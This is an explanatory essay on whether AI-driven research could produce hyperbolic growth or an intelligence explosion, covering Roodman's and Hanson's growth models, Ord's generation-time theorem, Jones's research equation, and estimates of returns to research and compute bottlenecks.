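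Roodman's paper fits a hyperbola to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, but adds random shocks at every moment. A plague or a lucky invention then shifts the later path, because future growth depends on the current level of output. When Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BC, one run reached infinite output before 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000.

The best-fitting growth exponent is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never blows up is about 1 in 10^69. These figures assume the model is correct. Other choices of data move the median to 2041 or 2060. The same method applied to population alone puts the blow-up in 2175, a delay that Roodman attributes to the fall in fertility. That date is about 150 years later than the one from the earlier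 population curve, which was fitted with sixty fewer years of data.

Output shows signs of a similar break. To test the model, Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulated futures. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

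The gap is easy to estimate because a hyperbola's growth rate depends only on p and the time left. Ignoring the shocks, a hyperbola with p = 1.55 that ends in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7 per cent. The median date therefore depends on a rapid return to a trend that the world economy has been falling behind for decades.

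Roodman thinks the fit shows that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, but he doesn't offer 2047 as a forecast. He thinks the economy could accelerate sharply or collapse. In one of his simulations, growth depletes natural resources, and output rises steeply and then falls to almost nothing. If the old pattern resumes, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

### A sequence of exponentials

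The same history can also be described as a few long periods of exponential growth with rare jumps between them. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) uses three exponentials in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years once it dominates. The average error of this fit is 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004.

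The comparison makes the exponentials look better than they should, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three. Recent growth has also been too slow for Hanson's curve, as it has for Roodman's. In Hanson's model, industry's contribution overtakes farming's in 2020, when the growth rate should have been midway between those of the two modes. Output would then have doubled every 12 or 13 years, but the latest doubling took 19.

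If growth is hyperbolic, its rate climbs continuously, and today's rate indicates how much time is left before the curve reaches infinity. In Hanson's account, the rate stays almost constant until a new kind of economy, which has been growing fast while still too small to notice, becomes large enough to dominate. If the next jump resembled earlier ones, growth would still be exponential afterwards, but output would double every one to three weeks, or in days according to a later version of the paper. Hanson is extrapolating from two or three earlier jumps, and he calls the evidence for the later estimate weak.

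Better statistical methods are unlikely to settle the matter, because the early data are poor. In one database that Roodman uses, the uncertainty in world population is 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures both Kremer and Roodman rely on, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The estimates also aren't independent, since scholars have often copied and adjusted one another's.

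Early figures for output are even less reliable, because they are mostly population multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. Hanson's account of the hunting period depends heavily on two population estimates. One, half a million people in 750,000 BC, seems to contain an arithmetical error. Roodman recalculated it from its stated assumptions and got nearly 10 million, more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BC.

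These errors don't undermine the general finding that growth has sped up enormously. When Roodman shifted all the figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty, his median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. The errors matter much more for deciding whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps, because that depends on the dates and sizes of changes thousands of years ago.

### Replacing people in the loop

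Hyperbolic growth lasts only as long as every part of the feedback loop behind it keeps working, and it may be impossible to tell from the data that fit the curve which part will fail. In 1960, nothing in two thousand years of population figures showed that richer parents would choose smaller families. The same problem arises when models of AI progress extend a feedback loop far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it.

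A richer economy can build more machines, even though greater wealth stopped leading to more people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call steady exponential growth "not a fact of nature" and describe how AI could let capital replicate and improve itself. Samuel Hammond objects, in Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, that such models are too sensitive to the returns to accumulating machines. If those returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows, and if they increase slightly, output blows up. The farmers in Kremer's model also faced diminishing returns because their land was fixed, but for most of history new ideas more than made up for this.

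## Why each round of improvement must get shorter

Kremer's equations treat growth as continuous, which is a reasonable approximation for a population because births happen every day. AI, however, improves in rounds. A company has to design and manufacture a chip before anything can run on it, and a better training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Whether growth can be hyperbolic depends on how long these rounds take.

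### Researchers who run on their own chips

Solomonoff (1985) reasoned in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that once machines matched the capacity of all human computer scientists, the price of computing would halve every two years instead of every four, and that the halving time would keep falling as more machines joined.

In Ord's simplified version, the machines get faster instead of more numerous. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving chips, and their first doubling of chip speed takes two years. They then move to the new chips, think twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year. The third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

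Yudkowsky was making this argument on a mailing list by 1996, using the same four-year figure. Hanson (1996) replied that computing power isn't the same as being smart. Yudkowsky (1998) then described the argument as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified an endless series of doublings.

Solomonoff was also cautious, writing that infinities like this one are usually a sign that the equations are no longer valid. Cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and only faith based on past performance supported the expectation that more would be discovered. In the version of his model that reached infinity in 11 years, he predicted only that the community of human and artificial computer scientists would grow at least a hundredfold.

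The argument requires researchers who run on the chips, rather than just use them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that chip speeds would then double every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because slow computers were not what held the engineers back. If the engineers were themselves software, chips from six doublings ahead would let them think 64 times as fast. But for their work to speed up as much, he also had to give them robots and sensors that sped up at the same rate. Otherwise they would spend most of their time waiting for the factory.

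### How slow the speed-up can be

In Ord's version, the researchers' speed doubles every round. Moravec's equations show that a far slower speed-up is enough. Count each fixed addition to knowledge as one round, and suppose again that the first takes two years. If the machines in round n are n times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. The rounds keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit. Ten rounds take about 5.9 years, a thousand take 15 and a million take 29. Moravec found exponential growth in this case.

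If speed in round n is proportional to n², the rounds take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. Moravec's 2003 equations put the threshold for a finite total time only just above n, although he had expected the total to be infinite for any growth rate between n and n². In Ord's restatement, the total is still infinite if speed grows as n log n, but finite if it grows as n(log n)².

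Early rounds can give the wrong impression of whether a process will blow up. One of the speed-ups Moravec tried in 1999 was e raised to the fourth root of n, where n is the round number. From about the fifth round to the 5,500th, it is smaller than a speed-up of n, yet it is the only one of the two that produces a blow-up.

### Harder doublings and a fixed delay

Ord's version also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, although later improvements are usually harder to find. Suppose each doubling needs m times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so each round takes m/2 times as long as the last. If m is 1.5, each round takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the blow-up comes after eight years. If m is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and chips double every two years forever. If m is 3,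 each round takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

The same arithmetic applies to software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Every doubling of efficiency lets twice as many of them run on the same chips. If the first doubling takes two papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. If each later doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

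If each round in the chip example, where m = 1, also includes half a year of manufacturing that faster thinking doesn't shorten, the rounds take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years. Later rounds approach half a year but never go below it. The table gives the length of each round in years.

| Round | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 1, plus half a year of manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
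| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 2 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.15 | 2 | 77 | 0.504 |
| First ten together | 4.0 | 7.5 | 20 | 227 | 9.0 |
| All rounds together | 4 | 8 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the series with manufacturing has completed two doublings. It completes its tenth after nine years, and from then on chip speed doubles about every six months. Growth therefore becomes exponential instead of reaching infinity in a finite time, with each doubling about five times as fast as the first.

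### Ord's theorem

Ord generalises this result. He calls the time it takes to go once round the loop, from a better system to the next one it helps to build, the generation time. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let T1, T2, T3 and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and let each round add some finite amount to A, the level of AI. Ord's theorem is that A blows up if and only if two conditions both hold:

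- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, all of the infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

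If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, no finite gain per round can make the level of A infinite by a finite date. Suppose A starts at 1 and each six-month round adds A² to it. A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and is above ten trillion after three years, but it is finite on every date. In the corresponding continuous equation, A grows at a rate of A² per six months and becomes infinite after six months, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

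The two differ because the continuous equation has no rounds. Every gain immediately speeds up the next one, just as continuously compounded interest immediately earns further interest. This is often a good approximation. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and Ord points out that listeners often can't hear the steps. The approximation is worse for a loop whose steps take several months.

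The condition on gains is easier to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, because both sums grow without limit. Ord concludes that a blow-up depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds.

He illustrates this with two extreme loops, which also show how little we can learn from the theorem about practical outcomes. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. The rounds' durations add up to infinity, so there is no blow-up, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after 25 months. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This loop blows up after about 101 years, but if A starts at zero, it is only around 10 after the first decade. A real process following the first loop would hit a physical limit long before anyone could tell that the loop doesn't blow up.

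### Generation time and doubling time

The doubling time of a loop is its generation time divided by the number of doublings per round. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time is convenient for comparing speeds, and it also works for continuous growth, where generation time has no meaning.

A falling doubling time can come from larger gains per round, shorter rounds or both. Suppose AI improves twofold in the first six-month round, fourfold in the next, then 16-fold and 256-fold. The average doubling time within each round falls from six months to three, then to six weeks and three weeks. This growth is super-exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time because each round still takes six months.

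Observers can therefore measure generation times as well. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of data, and for the later stage when it practises on tasks with checkable answers.

### How long real rounds take

According to Ord, the loops that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. The shortest involve rewriting scaffolding, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions. An AI system can do this in seconds.

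Experiments on training code can also be very short. In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program in which an AI agent edits a model's training code, trains the model for about five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improves, and repeats. His agent completed 126 experiments in one night, according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2026) wrote that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried the program on company data and reported 37 experiments overnight and a 19 per cent gain in performance.

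However, a five-minute experiment does not count as a generation of self-improvement, because the agent is improving a different model from the one it runs on. After a night of experiments, it is no better at research than it was before. An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding does improve itself, but Ord expects it to run out of useful changes quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Changing the model takes longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model with 32 billion parameters, states that pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Post-training, which adjusts the model's behaviour and improves particular skills, took another nine days, including at least a day lost to unstable hardware. After the first release, the developers continued one part of the post-training for 21 more days to produce an improved version. For the most advanced models of early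 2025, pretraining took about three months.

Training runs have been getting longer, whereas a blow-up would require them to get shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for notable models has grown 1.2-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every four years. But the length of a run is partly a business decision, and developers have chosen longer runs to get more capable models. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects the largest to reach that length around 2027. If progress sped up sharply, a model that took nine months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so Eth and Davidson expect developers to choose much shorter runs.

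For chips, the interval between launches can be much shorter than the generation time. The industry usually launches a new AI chip every one to two years, while Meta (2026) reports that it can release one every six months or less by reusing modular designs. But Meta also says that chips often reach production two years after design starts. If a chip took two years and a new one appeared every six months, four would be in progress at once. An AI system running on the first could help design the fifth at the earliest.

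New manufacturing technology takes even longer to develop. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, in 2001 the company assigned a small team to build a prototype. It shipped the first prototypes in 2006 and a pre-production system in 2010. Chipmakers began high-volume production with these machines only in 2019, according to ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*. ASML spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years.

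These loops run side by side, so the slow ones don't directly hold up the fast ones. Thousands of changes to scaffolding could be made during a single training run. A blow-up requires at least one loop, or some combination of them, to keep getting shorter and keep producing gains without waiting for the slower loops. Ord doubts that any does, because the shortest loops affect only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research, and he expects each of the others to have a minimum time that further improvement can't remove.

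### Retraining during a software explosion

If the stock of chips is fixed and all progress comes from better algorithms, the training run is the most obvious source of such a minimum. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he presents as a rough research note, Tom Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not stop it.

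He starts from an estimate that, ignoring retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Retraining adds a second step to each round, so the pace doubles only when research and training both take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the research time. To halve the training time, developers have to use one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

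Retraining slows a fast explosion more than a slow one. If it took one doubling of software to double the pace without retraining, it would take two doublings with it. Davidson also assumes that developers can spread the smaller training job over enough chips to finish it in half the time, and he warns that the delay could be much larger if they can't.

Davidson's spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. Under one middling set of assumptions, algorithmic efficiency reaches infinity after 5 months if better algorithms take effect immediately. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. Starting from a 100-day run, he finds that an explosion takes more than ten months unless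 the assumptions are very extreme.

The two results differ because the estimate of 20 per cent assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that training runs have been getting shorter all along, whereas the spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives suddenly, when training still takes months. Neither includes improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a model, which might allow a faster explosion.

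Both versions also leave out any minimum duration for training. The spreadsheet treats retraining as continuous, so each day's training immediately makes the AI researchers a little more productive. This is why it can reach infinity, as the continuous equation can. Eth and Davidson explain that if training happens in separate runs, each run must be shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later one is 25 per cent shorter than the one before, all the runs together take eight months. If each is only 10 per cent shorter, they take 20 months. Part of every efficiency gain must go towards shortening the runs, and Eth and Davidson accept that the rest might be too small to keep the explosion going.

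A minimum length for training runs would change the end of this process much more than the beginning. Suppose runs start at 60 days and shrink by 25 per cent each time, but can never take less than a week. They reach that minimum after eight runs, or about seven months. From then on, developers could train 52 new generations a year. Growth would no longer be hyperbolic, but it would hardly feel like a slowdown. So Davidson is probably right that retraining alone wouldn't prevent a long period of acceleration. By Ord's theorem, the minimum would rule out a blow-up if every generation needed retraining, but growth could still accelerate as long as each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

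### An explosion with a speed limit

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely, and he describes the path that growth might then take:

1. Humans do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. During this period growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a pace set by machines.
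4. AI approaches some upper limit, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

For example, suppose AI doubles by some measure in every round, rounds take a year when AI begins to take over the research, and each round after that is 10 per cent shorter than the last. Without a floor, the blow-up would come after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop shrinking after 24 doublings, a little over nine years in, and AI then doubles every month. At the ten-year mark it has grown more than eight-billion-fold, compared with about a thousandfold if the rounds had stayed a year long. If the upper limit were a trillion times the starting level, AI would come close to it within another year.

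This path depends on each round improving AI by a constant factor. If each round added only a constant amount, growth would be linear once rounds reached their minimum length. Growth is also unlikely to stay hyperbolic throughout the transition, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly as rounds approach that minimum.

Nobody knows how high the plateau would be. Ord argues that an explosion might stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip might be far from the physical limits of computing. Training data might lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. Progress could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process, so explosions that started from different systems might end at different levels.

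In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't conclude from this that the process is safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, growth would still be exponential, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety research, company decisions and public understanding might not speed up nearly as much. A company six months behind the leader would be five years behind at the old pace, which makes it more likely that a single developer would end up far ahead of everyone else.

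## Better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating even though physical compute stays fixed. This can happen only if better software increases the number of AI researchers faster than further improvements get harder to find.

### Jones's research equation

Most attempts to weigh the two effects start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to software, it is

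dA/dt = d L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and the d on the right is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

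With a fixed team and any β above 0, progress therefore slows down. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people. With AI researchers, the team grows whenever the software improves. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to effective compute, so in suitable units

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = d C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

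Since C doesn't change, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic if p is above 1, which means that the ratio r = λ/β is also above 1. A larger stock of chips would speed up the whole process but not change p.

The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the simplest case, where λ is 1, A^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far, so doubling that total multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings.

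If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, then β is 0.83 and p is 1.17. Each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.83, each doubling takes 2.3 times as much research as the last and 1.15 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 1.2, ten doublings take about six months, and the blow-up comes about nine months after the start. If r is 0.83, ten doublings take almost 21 months, and the tenth alone takes three and a half months.

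The AI workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. OpenAI's computing power could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million given the uncertainty, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than current models.

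### Estimating the returns to research

If research effort grows at a steady rate, Jones's equation implies that efficiency also settles into steady growth, at r times that rate. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, though both are hard to measure.

Chess engines have the best data on results, because their ratings form a continuous record of improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists a 2024 estimate of their returns by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a range of about 0.53 to 1.12. It is the only central estimate in his list below 1. But chess engines are a narrow kind of software, so their returns may be a poor guide to those of neural networks.

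Progress in the efficiency of neural networks is usually measured by how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in training falls. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared such estimates with the number of papers in each field, taken from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. They got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The interval for language models was entirely above 1, but for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, it ran from 0.38 to 2.71. They had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume progress was constant.

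| Estimate | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, from paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, adjusted to fit an explosion | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models, from paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – |
| Several areas of software (Eth and Davidson) | – | 1–4 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure effort. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research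 effort and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. If only staff count, r is 1.29. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, and including it would raise both estimates of r.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as better software. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 allows for improvements beyond training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, show how much such allowances matter. They start from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision and make five adjustments:

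- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training produces smarter AI researchers as well as more of them.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools.
- They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get to try ideas on ever larger computers, where nobody has yet picked the easiest ones.
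- They lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030.

Only the starting value is a measurement of returns. The adjustments nearly triple it and then cut the result by 70 per cent, and a moderate change to any of them could move the final estimate across the threshold.

The adjustment for larger computers may be the least secure. Davidson and Houlden base it on two estimates for the same image-recognition task. Efficiency doubles every nine months in one and every 16 months in the other, which holds capability fixed. But Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving only 2.6 for everything else. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode,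 gives the transformer, the design behind current language models, as an example of a breakthrough that helps only at large scale. If most progress depends on scale in this way, much of what looks like progress in software came partly from growth in compute, and r would be lower once compute stopped growing. Still, today's stock of chips is already enormous, and researchers may have missed many algorithms that would work well at its scale.

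How sharply progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and if the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, with λ at 1.4, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and about 44 months if λ were 0.5.

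Jones's equation may also break down when research effort grows this quickly. Economists have tested it on economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can do all AI research. They assume that it replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed. They then choose ranges for three main quantities:

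- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Efficiency can improve by a further 6 to 16 powers of ten before it reaches a limit, and r falls steadily to zero along the way.

They find a probability of about 60 per cent that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress at least ten. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the probabilities are about 40 and 10 per cent. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together have recently produced in a year. They assume each contributed half, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

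These results depend much more on the initial jump than on hyperbolic growth. Software efficiency had been doubling every three months, so an initial eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. If every quantity takes its median value, the equations give a shortest doubling time of about 10 days, so feedback barely shortens it further. Efficiency doubles about 24 times in the first year, which is enough for three years of overall progress. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, after only a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. If the limit is ten powers of ten away, efficiency has grown about 50-fold by then.

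Davidson and Houlden consider it plausible but unlikely that ten years of progress could happen in one year. This would need higher returns that stayed high until software was close to a distant limit. They rule out 30 years of progress in one year, unless there is a major change in how AI works. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models doesn't change these broad conclusions. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

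How far software can improve is the hardest part to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 calculations, compared with about 10^24 for a human brain over a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would make training 10,000 times as efficient. They expect software could go further, partly because people don't live long enough to make the best use of their brains. The Chinchilla scaling rule for language models recommends about 20 pieces of training data for every adjustable connection, but a brain has about 10^14 connections and, by their rough count, takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years.

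If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller brain that learned for much longer could perform as well with a small fraction of the compute. Forethought's James Tillman doubts this estimate, which implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Davidson and Houlden accept that the rule may not apply to brains, and suggest a gain of 10-fold to 100,000-fold from this source.

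### Good ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion underestimate how quickly research gets harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the subject itself gets harder no matter who studies it.

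He is right about this, but Jones's equation already includes it as β. Growth can still be hyperbolic if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last. In Thorstad's chip example, research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years. If chip capacity doubled every two years, each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before, which is well below this threshold. The productivity of drug research has fallen much faster, but new drugs don't produce more drug researchers.

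Thorstad also argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement. But the number of researchers compounds too, so the decline would end the acceleration only if it got steeper. With r at 1.2, it wouldn't have to get much steeper, because acceleration would stop if each doubling took twice as much research as the last instead of 1.78 times as much. Davidson and Houlden assume that something like this happens, which is why acceleration ends so early in their median case.

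The objection from diminishing returns is much stronger against a long explosion than against a short one. Thorstad goes further and thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. The hypothesis he rejects is that intelligence will grow by orders of magnitude, which is more than these models of efficiency are meant to show. But diminishing returns can't justify that much confidence about whether the software loop speeds up or slows down, because most of the estimates of r have ranges that include values above and below 1.

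He also objects that bottlenecks can limit the speedup. If nine-tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is the compute needed for experiments.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If they could make up for a shortage by thinking harder, millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute are complementary inputs, which cannot replace one another, most of those researchers would have to wait to run experiments.

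Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using twice as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If compute per researcher more than doubles, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. If it less than doubles, the elasticity is below 1 and they are complements. If the elasticity is zero, the company always needs the two in the same proportion.

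The table shows how much faster research would go with 900 times as much labour, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, and with an unlimited amount. It assumes that compute is fixed, that labour and compute start with equal weight, and that researchers work perfectly in parallel.

| Elasticity of substitution | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster |
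| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 30 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 300 times | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an illustrative elasticity of 0.83 and gets a maximum speed-up of about 30-fold. Any elasticity below 1 rules out a blow-up unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion without AI. The table also shows that a bottleneck can still allow a very large speed-up. A 30-fold speed-up that lasted a year would produce decades of software progress.

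Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the compute used for research. They then checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

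The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which is what happens when buyers can easily replace one input with another.

But the training runs for the most advanced models had also grown enormously. If researchers can learn whether an idea works only by testing it at close to that size, they need a certain number of large experiments, and each had become more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments as the input instead of compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The companies had spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive,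 as buyers do when they can't do without something.

The two results therefore come from the same data but rest on different assumptions about whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

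More efficient software wouldn't necessarily remove the bottleneck. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets developers train a more capable model on the same chips. If experiments have to scale up with that model, researchers can run no more of them than before. Predicting large-scale results more accurately from small tests would help. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and AI might improve on this.

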